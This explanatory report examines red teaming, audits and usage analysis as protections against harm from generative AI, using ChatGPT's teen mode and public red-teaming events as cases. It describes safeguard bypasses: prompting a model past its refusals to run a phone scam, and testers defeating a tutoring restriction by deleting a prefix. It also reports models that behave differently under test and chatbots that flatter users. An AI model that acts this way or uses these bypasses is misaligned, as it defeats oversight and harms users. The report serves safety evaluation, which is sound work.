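# How well auditing, red teaming and privacy-preserving data collection protect people from generative AI products

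## The three practices and what it would mean for them to work

Generative AI products are services that produce text, images, audio or video at a user's request. The best known are general chatbots, companion apps that play a friend or partner, and image generators. The companies behind them look for harm in three main ways. Red teaming means trying to make a system produce harmful output to find its faults. An audit is a structured assessment of a system or a company against a stated standard, by its own staff or by outsiders. Privacy-preserving data collection means gathering information about real use with methods meant to avoid exposing any one person's conversations. People who work on AI safety disagree about how well these practices protect people.

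ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, shows where each practice applies. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Many are children. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research body within the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports that 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds in a 2026 survey mentioned ChatGPT when asked about chatbots. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users get this version automatically if they give an age in that range or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. It limits sensitive content more tightly, and a parent who links an account can receive a notification in some high-risk situations.

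### One chatbot, before and after release

OpenAI's testing starts with the model, the trained network that generates the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a new model in September, reports the model's scores on sets of difficult conversations. One set, for under-18s, covers self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The new model scored better than its predecessor in all six categories. OpenAI also red-teamed it, using other AI models to write prompts meant to break down its refusals. Some of these models adapted their prompts to its answers over several turns.

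Even at this stage, OpenAI took its hard test conversations from difficult examples in real traffic. The company warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often ChatGPT goes wrong in ordinary use, because it picked the cases for being hard.

An audit can take place before or after release. The Youth AI Safety Institute assessed ChatGPT for Teens from the outside, using test accounts. Its staff ran a set of prompts on teen accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again when the new mode reached their accounts, for a total of more than 4,000. They scored the results against the Institute's own standard, which has eight principles and a 95% pass mark on five severe harms. ChatGPT missed the pass mark on three of the five, and the Institute rated it an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. The Institute takes money from the AI industry, including makers of products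 it evaluates, but says it alone controls what it publishes. Some of the tests predate Astra's release, so these results and the system card's don't all describe the same model.

Once millions of people are using the product, their conversations are the best evidence of how it affects them. Staff could not read them all, and few users would want them to. The usual solution is aggregate usage analysis, in which software sorts conversations into groups and counts how many are in each. An analyst might learn how many conversations mentioned self-harm last week without reading any of them.

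### Benchmarks, filters and a loose vocabulary

Companies often report these practices alongside two other things that serve different purposes. One is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks are good for comparing models, but they cover only harms that somebody has already thought to write down. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to distinguish benchmarking from red teaming. The Microsoft red team it describes explores harms that nobody has yet defined, and its findings may later lead to a benchmark. In one operation, the team tested whether a language model could run a telephone scam. They used prompts to get past the model's refusals, gave it persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a working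 demonstration of an automated scammer, which a standard set of questions would not have done.

Red teaming and benchmarking can overlap. OpenAI's system card uses a fixed set of attack prompts as a benchmark, but the prompts came from red teaming, in which attacker models generated them against earlier models.

A live filter is software that checks messages during a conversation and blocks some of them. Parental alerts similarly act on a single account. Both are safeguards, and the three practices are ways of finding out whether safeguards work.

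The term "red teaming" is used loosely. The Microsoft team plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident as well as attackers, though the term suggests only attackers. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) describes a public red-teaming contest in Las Vegas whose closing session included a discussion of whether the event should be called red teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still describes the field as fragmented and short of standard methods. The public therefore learns very little from a company's statement that it red-teamed a product unless the company also says who did the testing, what they tested and for how long.

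### Why a product can fail where its model passed

The Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort messages or accounts into categories) and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers. It is not a separate model. The consumer product includes both the model and these additions, and each part can change what a user experiences.

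Age checks are the clearest example of a protection that can fail even when the model responds to a user's age. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes the tests as a member of the Institute's team. Over a week, the testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, hinting at puberty and middle-school homework and finally stating that they were 13. One reply began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The model had used the stated age in its reply, but the account stayed in the adult version, without the teen protections. A test of how well the model treats a known 13-year-old could find no problems and still miss this fault.

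The parent alerts are a second, disputed case. Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Fowler reports that the wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a lower count, perhaps for a narrower set of tests, and reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. According to Fowler, OpenAI disclosed after the tests that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. That delay would explain some of the missing alerts on new accounts, but not the failures testers saw well after it had passed. Either way, the problem lies outside the model, however good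 or bad its replies to the teenager were.

The Institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history. If so, what a tester finds with a new account may not hold for a teenager with a year-old one. Instructions and the interface can also undo a protection. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT tutors a child instead of supplying answers, but the testers got around this restriction by deleting a short prefix that the app had added to their message.

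Testing a model alone can also overstate the risk of the product. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's refusals) without the classifiers that guard the public service, so some attacks that succeeded in testing would fail against ChatGPT. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model alone may not carry over to the finished system, and that testers who ignore the filters and databases around the model will miss faults that real attackers use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats tests of models and tests of whole systems as complements. For consumer protection, testing the whole product matters more, because the product is all the public uses.

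### From finding a harm to preventing it

For any of the three practices to protect someone from a harm, five things have to happen. Someone must look for the harm, and they must find it. People with authority must judge it serious enough to act on. The company must then fix it, and the fix must still work when the product is back in use.

Each of these steps can fail even when nobody is negligent. Testers looking for harms, for example, can miss those that aren't on their list. When GAO, the US Congress's audit office, surveyed developers' practices in October 2024, several companies said that their red teams tested for autonomous replication, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A team testing only for those risks would not find that a chatbot helps a teenager hide an eating disorder. OpenAI's under-18 tests show that at least one developer has since expanded its list.

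*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) shows that how discriminatory a model appears varies heavily with the choice of red team and technique. A newer difficulty, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn of in the second *International AI Safety Report*, is that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so their behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

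How serious a finding is depends on the standard used to judge it. Fowler reports that after the launch of Teen mode, ChatGPT more often urged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Over the same period, the share of its replies that named a crisis line fell from 33% to 23% for prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource. That is a fault by the reviewers' standard, but a company that cared most about steering teenagers towards people they know could see the same replies as progress.

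The people who find a problem are usually not the people who fix it. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. GAO noted that experts warned red teaming may miss a vulnerability or find one that is never patched.

*Reality Check* (2025) also recommends repeated rounds of red teaming to catch updates that weaken a working safeguard, and OpenAI does retest new models against old jailbreaks. Repeated testing seems worthwhile because the crisis-line figures fell after an update that OpenAI had advertised as adding protection. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether Teen mode or something else OpenAI changed in those weeks caused the drop, but a teenager in trouble would have received the worse replies either way.

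A made-up example shows how the losses add up. Suppose a product has 100 faults, each capable of doing someone serious harm. Testers look in the right places for 80% of them and find 70% of those. Managers judge 80% of the discovered faults serious enough to act on, engineers repair 75% of that group, and 80% of the repairs hold. None of these rates looks disgraceful. But the number of faults still on course for a lasting repair drops from 100 to 80, then to 56, 45, 34 and finally 27:

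0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 ≈ 0.27

So 73 faults remain. With a 90% success rate at every step, 41 would remain.

Finding more faults leads to more lasting repairs, but only up to a limit. Suppose the company adds usage analysis to its red teaming, and that the analysis has the same 56% chance of catching each fault, independently of the red team. Together they catch about 81 faults instead of 56. Both hand their findings to the same managers and engineers, who turn only 48% of discovered faults into lasting repairs (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80). The number of lasting repairs therefore rises from 27 to about 39, and it could not exceed 48 even if the company found all 100 faults.

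Real faults are not equally dangerous. If the 27 repaired faults were the ones users ran into most often, the repairs might prevent most of the harm. The speed of repair also matters, because a repair doesn't help people the fault has already hurt. In a product with as many users as ChatGPT, a fault that hurts one user in a million each week hurts about 1,200 people for every week it goes unrepaired.

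### Serious harm, and three views of what prevents it

Serious harm covers death, injury, sexual exploitation, severe psychological harm, major financial loss and the exposure of intimate information. Some of these harms may already be the subject of lawsuits. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched the teen version while facing multiple lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths. Fowler counts at least a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. The allegations in these lawsuits do not establish what caused a death.

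Other victims may never have used the product. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe such harms are remain limited. Without a good initial count, it is hard to show that any of the three practices has reduced harm. A company that studies conversations to protect its users could also expose their intimate information itself.

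There are roughly three views on what would prevent such harms. Developers generally hold that layered testing is a sound safeguard, and OpenAI describes its layers as refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection outside the live conversation. Advocates of independent scrutiny answer that testing protects the public only if outsiders get enough access to check the company's work and are free to publish what they find. Others, including Singh and colleagues, think neither is enough. They write that red teaming "is not a plan" and that it can support accountability only where laws, regulations and enforcement already protect people from harm.

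## The case for red teaming

Developers' confidence in layered testing rests largely on red teaming, and their main argument for it is that attackers adapt. The questions in a benchmark stay the same whatever the model answers. A person who wants a harmful answer rephrases the request, tries another angle or keeps talking for an hour, and developers argue that only a tester who does the same will find the worst a product can do. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view after working with Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. It values the competitions because they show what determined attackers can find in models that already resist known, fixed attacks. A benchmark made up of those attacks can reveal little more about such models.

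Red teams can also adapt quickly. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, gives the example of self-harm communities, whose slang keeps changing. A red team can put the new words into its next batch of prompts, whereas the owners of a benchmark have to revise the test. Ofcom also thinks that most firms, even small ones, could afford a useful exercise.

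The developers also argue that faults are cheapest to fix before release, when they have not yet hurt customers and the company can still retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the launch. It is hard to dispute that early fixes reduce harm, but the claim that they save money lacks evidence. Ofcom found that no firm publishes the full cost of a red-team exercise, so outsiders can't compare it with the cost of repairs after launch.

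Early testing has changed some releases before the products had any customers. OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, its software for imitating speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

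### An exercise from start to finish

Ofcom divides a red-team exercise into four stages: planning it, running it, analysing the results and acting on them. It illustrates them with a fictional social media service whose users are mostly children. The people running the service want to add a chatbot that produces text and pictures, but worry that it will produce content about eating disorders.

Planning starts with the choice of harm. Testers in an open-ended exercise look for anything alarming, but this exercise targets only eating disorder content, so the team needs a definition of that content, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Without a definition, two testers could disagree about whether the same reply about counting calories is a fault. The service recruits an outside specialist in eating disorders and child safety to work with its own staff. Together they read the research,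 look at eating disorder content that users have already met elsewhere on the service, and ask the company that built the underlying model for the results of its own tests.

The team then writes scenarios and personas for the testers to follow. One persona is a child who follows exercise, food and celebrity accounts and might come across harmful content by accident. Another is a child who already has an eating disorder and searches for such content using the code words of the communities that share it. If testers used only the second persona, the team would not learn whether the chatbot shows harmful content to children who aren't looking for it.

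The testers then talk to the chatbot. In Ofcom's example, they write the first prompts by hand and use a language model to produce variations until they have 10,000. An advantage of working by hand is that a tester can spend the rest of the session on one way of framing a question if it keeps producing bad answers.

To score the replies, the team runs them through software that detects eating disorder content, then calculates how often the chatbot failed, overall and for each type of content and prompt. A pass-or-fail score can hide whether the model refused a dangerous request or gave a harmless reply only because it misunderstood. The difference matters because a model that misunderstands a request today may answer it after an upgrade. ActiveFence, a company that tests AI models for safety, has used a five-point scale that separates the two cases.

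The team also has to rank the faults by how serious they are and how likely users are to encounter them. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a fault that appears only after a long exchange, such as one of more than 20 turns, because ordinary users don't talk to chatbots for that long. People who use a chatbot as a companion often do, so the maker of a companion app could badly underestimate such faults if it ranked them as it would for a search assistant.

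The fictional chatbot performs worse with pictures than with text. The service adds filters to both the users' prompts and the chatbot's output, shares its findings with the model's developer and with groups that support people with eating disorders, and delays the launch until the filters are in place. Ofcom also advises testing again after every major change, including the addition of a safeguard. Experts told Ofcom that some real firms don't fix the problems they find because they are eager to launch.

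Ofcom estimates that red teaming the chatbot takes a team of 12 a total of 143 person-days. The team spends 55 of those days attacking the chatbot and 88 on planning, analysis and writing up. Only one member is a specialist in the harm, and that person works 33 days, none of them during the attack. The estimate excludes the costs of repairs and computing, though Ofcom expects computing costs to be minor for most services.

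### Experts, crowds, the public and software

The cost of a red-teaming exercise and the faults it finds depend on who the testers are. The pay rates below come from Ofcom and describe separate exercises on different models. The last column is partly inferred from the type of tester, so the comparison is rough.

| Who attacks | Cost | Coverage | Faults they tend to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | About $100 an hour for OpenAI's GPT-4 testers | Narrow but deep | Errors that only a specialist would recognise |
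| Crowdworkers | $15 to $20 an hour at Anthropic | Broad, in everyday language | Replies that any reader would call harmful |
| The public | Free labour, but organisers pay for prizes, equipment and grading | Many backgrounds, little time on each harm | Falsehoods and biases that come out in ordinary talk |
| Software | Low for each extra prompt | Thousands of variations on harms already on the list | Weak spots that depend on wording |

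OpenAI brought in 50 specialists to test GPT-4, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on it during the six months before its release. At $100 an hour, their fees would total $50,000 to $200,000. Experts are worth the money when a layperson can't tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Knowledge of a language and its culture is also expertise. ActiveFence's specialists wrote more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, with the help of native speakers. To test for hate speech in Bengali, they used the phrasing of Bangladeshi nationalist attacks on Hindus, which a tester in California would be unlikely to think of.

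The best-documented early use of crowdworkers is a 2022 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic hired 324 people to attack a set of its own models, which it did not name. Over eight months they produced nearly 40,000 prompts, about 120 each. Ofcom cites the study as evidence that large-scale human red teaming is slow and expensive, even at crowdworkers' rates.

Software removes that bottleneck because one language model can write the prompts while another program scores the answers. Ofcom cites research in which machine-written prompts compared well with human ones for diversity and complexity. The scoring is less reliable. When Ofcom studied tools for detecting hate speech, one popular tool missed 87% of the hate speech in a test set. Ofcom also heard from a developer whose own software had mistaken pictures of belly buttons for sexual content. Human reviewers make mistakes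 too, and one interviewee said they often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reading.

Public exercises can reach places that company teams neglect. In November 2024 Singapore's government ran one with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), the aim was to correct for the Western focus of most red teaming. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They object that such events let people test only systems that companies have already built and give them no say in what companies build.

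### What an attack success rate counts

Teams often sum up an exercise with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced harmful output:

attack success rate = attempts judged harmful ÷ all attempts

The judge can be a person or a program. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, show that the seemingly simple formula leaves much open to interpretation. They argue that comparisons between published success rates often mean very little.

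Suppose a tester makes ten harmful requests ten times each, and 12 of the 100 replies are harmful. Those 12 replies come from six of the ten requests. If the team counts replies, the success rate is 12%. Many teams instead count requests, and treat a request as successful if any of its replies was harmful. This gives a success rate of 60% for the same conversations.

If the team's judge makes mistakes, it might catch 9 of the 12 harmful replies and wrongly flag 11 of the 88 harmless ones. It would then report 20 successes in 100 replies instead of 12, and 11 of those 20 would be false alarms.

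Repetition can push the rate per request close to 100%. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply each time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 tries is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison of two ways of attacking a model. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the higher scorer had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the other had one. The comparison was unfair, but counting repeated attempts can be reasonable, because a product with a billion users may well receive the same request 392 times, whether from one person or many.

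An imperfect judge can also make equally safe products look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge can still report a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if, for example, it catches 90% of the harmful replies from one system and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, while for the other system those figures are 76% and 16%:

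0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46

The choice of requests matters just as much. One published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. It also had ten prompts on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten, so a model could be marked as failing most of that category for giving helpful answers.

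None of this applies to red teaming that doesn't try to measure anything. A single harmful reply proves that the product can produce it, however many prompts were tried, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof". Finding no harmful reply is much weaker evidence that the product can't produce one.

### From 2,244 testers to 1.8 million attempts

In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted the first large public red teaming exercise. One of the organisers describes it in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. The group first planned to test image generators but switched to text because disturbing pictures affect people much more than disturbing words. The organisers cited Anthropic's crowdworker study when they pitched the idea. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied models on the condition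 that participants would not know which model they were attacking.

Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a law or defend forced child labour. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* notes that the organisers brought in 220 community college students and others whom the industry usually leaves out of a technology's early stages. This diversity made the grading harder. At a trial run at Howard University, which had about one grader for every five participants, an organiser found several submissions impossible to judge without the right cultural background.

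*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data, lists 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. The success rate was therefore 42% of submissions or 15% of conversations. The slide gives 45% for submissions, which doesn't match its own counts. The 42% figure leaves out everyone who tried, failed and submitted nothing.

The rates also varied widely by challenge. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76% of submissions that tried to show faulty maths, 61% of those for false geography, 45% of those for false legal information and 20% of those for excusing human rights abuses. One well-known trick for getting around a chatbot's instructions failed in all 580 tries.

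Journalists drew opposite lessons from these results when the organisers published them in April 2024. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) presented them as a sign that the defenders were losing. ITPro Today concluded that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but very easy to lead into error. The success rates fit ITPro Today's conclusion better. Asking a question that contained a false assumption was the surest way to get a false answer. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot accepted the premise, although Qatar produces no significant amount of iron.

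According to the summary of the organisers' report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), users who share opinions and personal details with a chatbot may innocently steer it towards telling them what they want to hear. This is probably the exercise's most useful finding for consumer protection, because people steer chatbots this way without meaning to attack anything.

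The exercise could not show which company's product was safest, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied systems with extra layers of protection. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a second event at DEF CON in 2024 as less flashy and more procedural. Participants studied a single model, OLMo, and wrote reports on any behaviour that fell outside its documented purpose. *To Err is AI* (2024) records 200 reports from 495 people, who earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

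By 2025 public exercises had become far larger. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK government's AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymous models to produce any of 44 harmful behaviours. The models were working as AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk. Participants succeeded 62,000 times, and the prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 for each success.

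Those successes amount to about 3.4% of attempts. The lower rate than DEF CON's 15% does not show that models had become safer, because the targets, the tasks and the unit of counting all differ. The exercise better supports the developers' argument about adaptive attackers, since people who kept trying and could learn from each failure produced tens of thousands of working attacks despite a low success rate. NIST also found, in its own analysis of competition results, that attacks which worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. A fault that testers find in a well-defended product may therefore also affect many others.

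### How practitioners choose what to test

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, 12 of whom had created their own datasets of red-teaming prompts and ten of whom had reused existing ones. To recruit them, the researchers ranked makers and users of public red-teaming datasets by how often others had downloaded or cited their work, and invited 76.

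Habit and convenience explained many of the choices. People who reused a dataset also adopted its definition of harm and seldom questioned it. Some picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made their results easier to compare but carried over any gaps. One interviewee focused on requests for illegal advice, which they considered more severe than fake news about celebrities. Another, whose team was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Long lists could also cover fewer harms than their length suggested; one interviewee found that most entries in a list of more than 100 harmful actions reworded the same few.

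Twenty of the 22 interviewees thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. Success in a search means covering many prompts and finding many failures, which makes it easy to overlook who those failures would hurt. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees tended to judge risks for people in general, without asking about children or older adults. Nineteen tested only exchanges of one message and one reply. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one said it would take a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

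These findings apply more to academic research than to teams inside large companies, because 15 of the interviewees were PhD students and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to talk. A company with its own child-safety staff may choose its tests differently, as OpenAI's under-18 tests suggest. But published datasets shape what outside researchers can check, and a gap in a dataset is likely to reappear in the work of everyone who uses it.

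On this evidence, the developers are right that red teaming reliably finds faults. Paid crowds, hackers at a convention and competitors online all produced harmful or false output from models that their makers had tried to make safe. The number of successes doesn't show whether the faults they found were the important ones. At DEF CON, participants held 1,668 conversations in which they tried to get a chatbot to make arithmetic mistakes. None of the 21 challenges dealt with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, because the organisers had avoided topics likely to distress the participants.

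## The case for independent audits

A company that red-teams its own product chooses which harms to look for, just as the organisers at DEF CON decided which harms to leave out of their challenges. The company also decides how bad a reply must be before it counts and how much of the result to publish. Advocates of independent audits object to this even when the testers are skilled and honest, because the public can't tell whether a test was thorough or designed to suit the company.

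Advocates of independent audits want an auditor with no stake in the result to apply a standard fixed beforehand, so that the company can't change the pass mark after seeing its score. The auditor also needs enough access to check the company's claims about itself, and the freedom to publish a bad result. A company can mislead even an independent auditor by controlling what the auditor sees, and full access doesn't protect the public if the auditor can't publish the findings.

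Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, concede that a company's own staff have an important advantage because they can see material that privacy and intellectual property rules keep from outsiders. But outsiders tend to distrust what a company reports about itself, and managers can ignore internal recommendations that threaten the business. Mökander and colleagues expect both problems to be worse in a fast-moving, competitive industry, so they favour outside auditors.

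### What companies leave out when they audit themselves

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to test their models before release. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten self-audits of language models published by four of these companies (five by Anthropic, two each by Google and Meta, and one by OpenAI) and found 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination.

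Seventeen of the 23 assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased reply or started from openly hateful material. In one example, a user asks for jokes about a Muslim wheelchair user, and the model passes if it refuses. Most people never ask for anything like that. A teacher might innocently ask for a story about a star student helping a struggling classmate, but one model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling classmate. One such story is unobjectionable, but a thousand with the same casting are harmful, and a test that scores replies one at a time will not detect that pattern.

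The companies also relied on one another's software. Anthropic used data that an OpenAI moderation tool had labelled, Meta used test sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI used a test scored with a Google tool. A problem that one company's tool misses could therefore go unnoticed in a competitor's audit.

The study is good evidence that these companies neglected ordinary use when they tested for bias, but the self-audits cover only models from 2023 and 2024. Shieh and Monroe-White count an evaluation among the 17 if it fits their description "to varying extents", so other readers might reach a different number. They looked only at bias, so the count excludes tests for self-harm or sexual content, which OpenAI now runs for under-18s. They also did not compare the companies with outside testers, whose work has gaps too, such as the habit of testing only single exchanges.

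### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues divide audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit covers the company's procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities. A model audit covers the trained model before anyone builds a product on it, including how well it handles unexpected prompts and how easily an attacker can extract its training data. An application audit covers the product. It first checks that the product's purpose is lawful and suits the model, then examines how the product affects users.

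The faults in this table are invented, but they show how differently the three audits would treat the same companion chatbot.

| Audit | Could find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Staff record users' reports of self-harm, but nobody has the job of reading them | A character that sulks when a teenager says goodnight |
| Model | The model agrees with delusions more readily as a conversation gets longer | A broken age check, or hidden instructions that make the character act jealous |
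| Application | The app offers romantic role play to a user who has given her age as 13 | Why the fault exists, and whether managers knew about it |

Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every company that develops generative models, but would audit applications more selectively. A companion app popular with teenagers should be among the first applications audited, because its maker may have rented the model from another company and added the character, memory and age check itself.

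Even an application audit can struggle to establish how a product affects people. An auditor can show that an app's character discourages users from logging off, but may be unable to tell whether the app made those users lonelier or they were already lonely when they chose it. Mökander and colleagues compare the problem to the long effort to establish whether Facebook's recommendations polarise its users.

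A fixed standard lets an auditor give a clear pass or fail, but only on the harms it lists, a weakness it shares with benchmarks. Companies may also learn to meet the standard without making the product safer. In an open-ended audit, the auditor can look for unlisted harms, but the findings are harder to compare and easier for a company to dispute. Mökander and colleagues therefore recommend open-ended audits of companies and models, and audits of finished products against a fixed standard.

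### What each level of access adds

An auditor who uses an ordinary account sees what the public sees, and the company can't prepare special answers for test accounts if it doesn't know which ones they are. But the auditor can't tell whether a safe reply came from the model or from a filter, and the company may change the product during the test.

Programmed access, in which the auditor's software sends messages directly, makes it practical to run thousands of conversations. Mökander and colleagues think this access is enough for most application audits. That holds only if the auditor's messages pass through the same instructions, filters and age checks as a paying customer's.

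An auditor with access to the model's internals can alter it, study how the company trained it, and switch off safeguards one at a time to learn which matter. Records of real conversations can show how often a fault occurs in use, although they raise privacy problems.

Auditors can learn what the company knew, and when, from internal documents and interviews with staff. For example, an engineer's email warning that the age check fails would change how they interpret their other findings. Mökander and colleagues consider this level of access necessary for governance audits and point out that auditors of company IT systems routinely have it. But it usually requires a confidentiality agreement, so auditors with this access may be less free than others to tell the public what they find.

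### A test with simulated teenagers

Outsiders usually test how a chatbot responds to children by posing as children. Suppose a team wants to know whether a companion app responds safely when a 14-year-old hints at an eating disorder. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team opens ten accounts for 14-year-olds and, for comparison, ten for 25-year-olds that are otherwise identical. If the app answers both groups alike, its teen protections are making no difference in these conversations.

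The team writes 20 scripts of 12 messages each with help from clinicians. In one, a girl mentions skipping lunch, and in another, she asks how to hide her weight loss from her mother. Testers send the messages word for word because testers who improvise may push harder on the accounts they expect to fail. This makes the comparison fair but the conversation less natural, since a real teenager would react to the app's replies.

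Every account goes through every script once, which gives ten runs of each script and 200 conversations in total for each age group. The team needs the repeated runs because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, and a single reply might be unusually good or bad. Testers clear the app's memory between scripts so that one conversation doesn't affect the next.

Two coders then read the conversations without knowing which age group they came from, and mark each one as harmful or harmless using a written definition. On the 200 teen conversations, they both mark 36 as harmful and 144 as harmless, and they disagree about 20. Their agreement is therefore 90%, which sounds better than it is. Most of the conversations were harmless, so two people marking them at random would often agree too. One coder marked 24% as harmful and the other 22%, which gives an expected agreement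 by chance of:

0.24 × 0.22 + 0.76 × 0.78 ≈ 0.646

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the part due to chance. It is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely:

(0.900 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.72

Many researchers would accept an agreement score of 0.72 between coders. A much lower score would suggest that the definition of harm was too vague to apply. Even a high score does not prove the coders right, because they may share a mistaken idea of what is harmful.

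A third reader settles the 20 disagreements and marks four of those conversations as harmful, bringing the total to 40 out of 200, or 20%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.055

This suggests a range of about 14.5% to 25.5%, but the formula treats all 200 conversations as independent, and ten runs of the same script are likely to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, to nearly 11 percentage points. Running 100 scripts twice each would have given a margin of about 6 points with the same number of conversations. New scripts improve precision more than repeated runs do, so a test can look more precise than it is when judged by its total number of prompts.

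Suppose 22% of the adult conversations were harmful. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the team has no good evidence that the app protects teenagers any better than adults. The company could not dismiss the result as a single unrepresentative screenshot. But the 20% applies only to these scripts, and the margin of error doesn't measure how closely they resemble what real teenagers write.

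### Legal protection for outside testers

The testers in this example lied about their ages and wrote about self-harm, both of which may break an app's terms of service. The company could close their accounts or, at worst, sue them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that this threat discourages people from testing AI products and from publishing what they find.

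Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing faults, as many software companies already promise security researchers. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies already run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider them a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in.

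One objection is that anyone caught misusing a chatbot could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or that companies offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting would help academics more than a worried parent or a journalist working alone.

More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024, but legal progress has been slow. That October, US copyright authorities refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on breaking digital locks. They thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own services, which an exemption would not change. A later paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), calls for standard reports of AI flaws and for disclosure programmes that protect the people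 who submit them.

### California's Adam's Law

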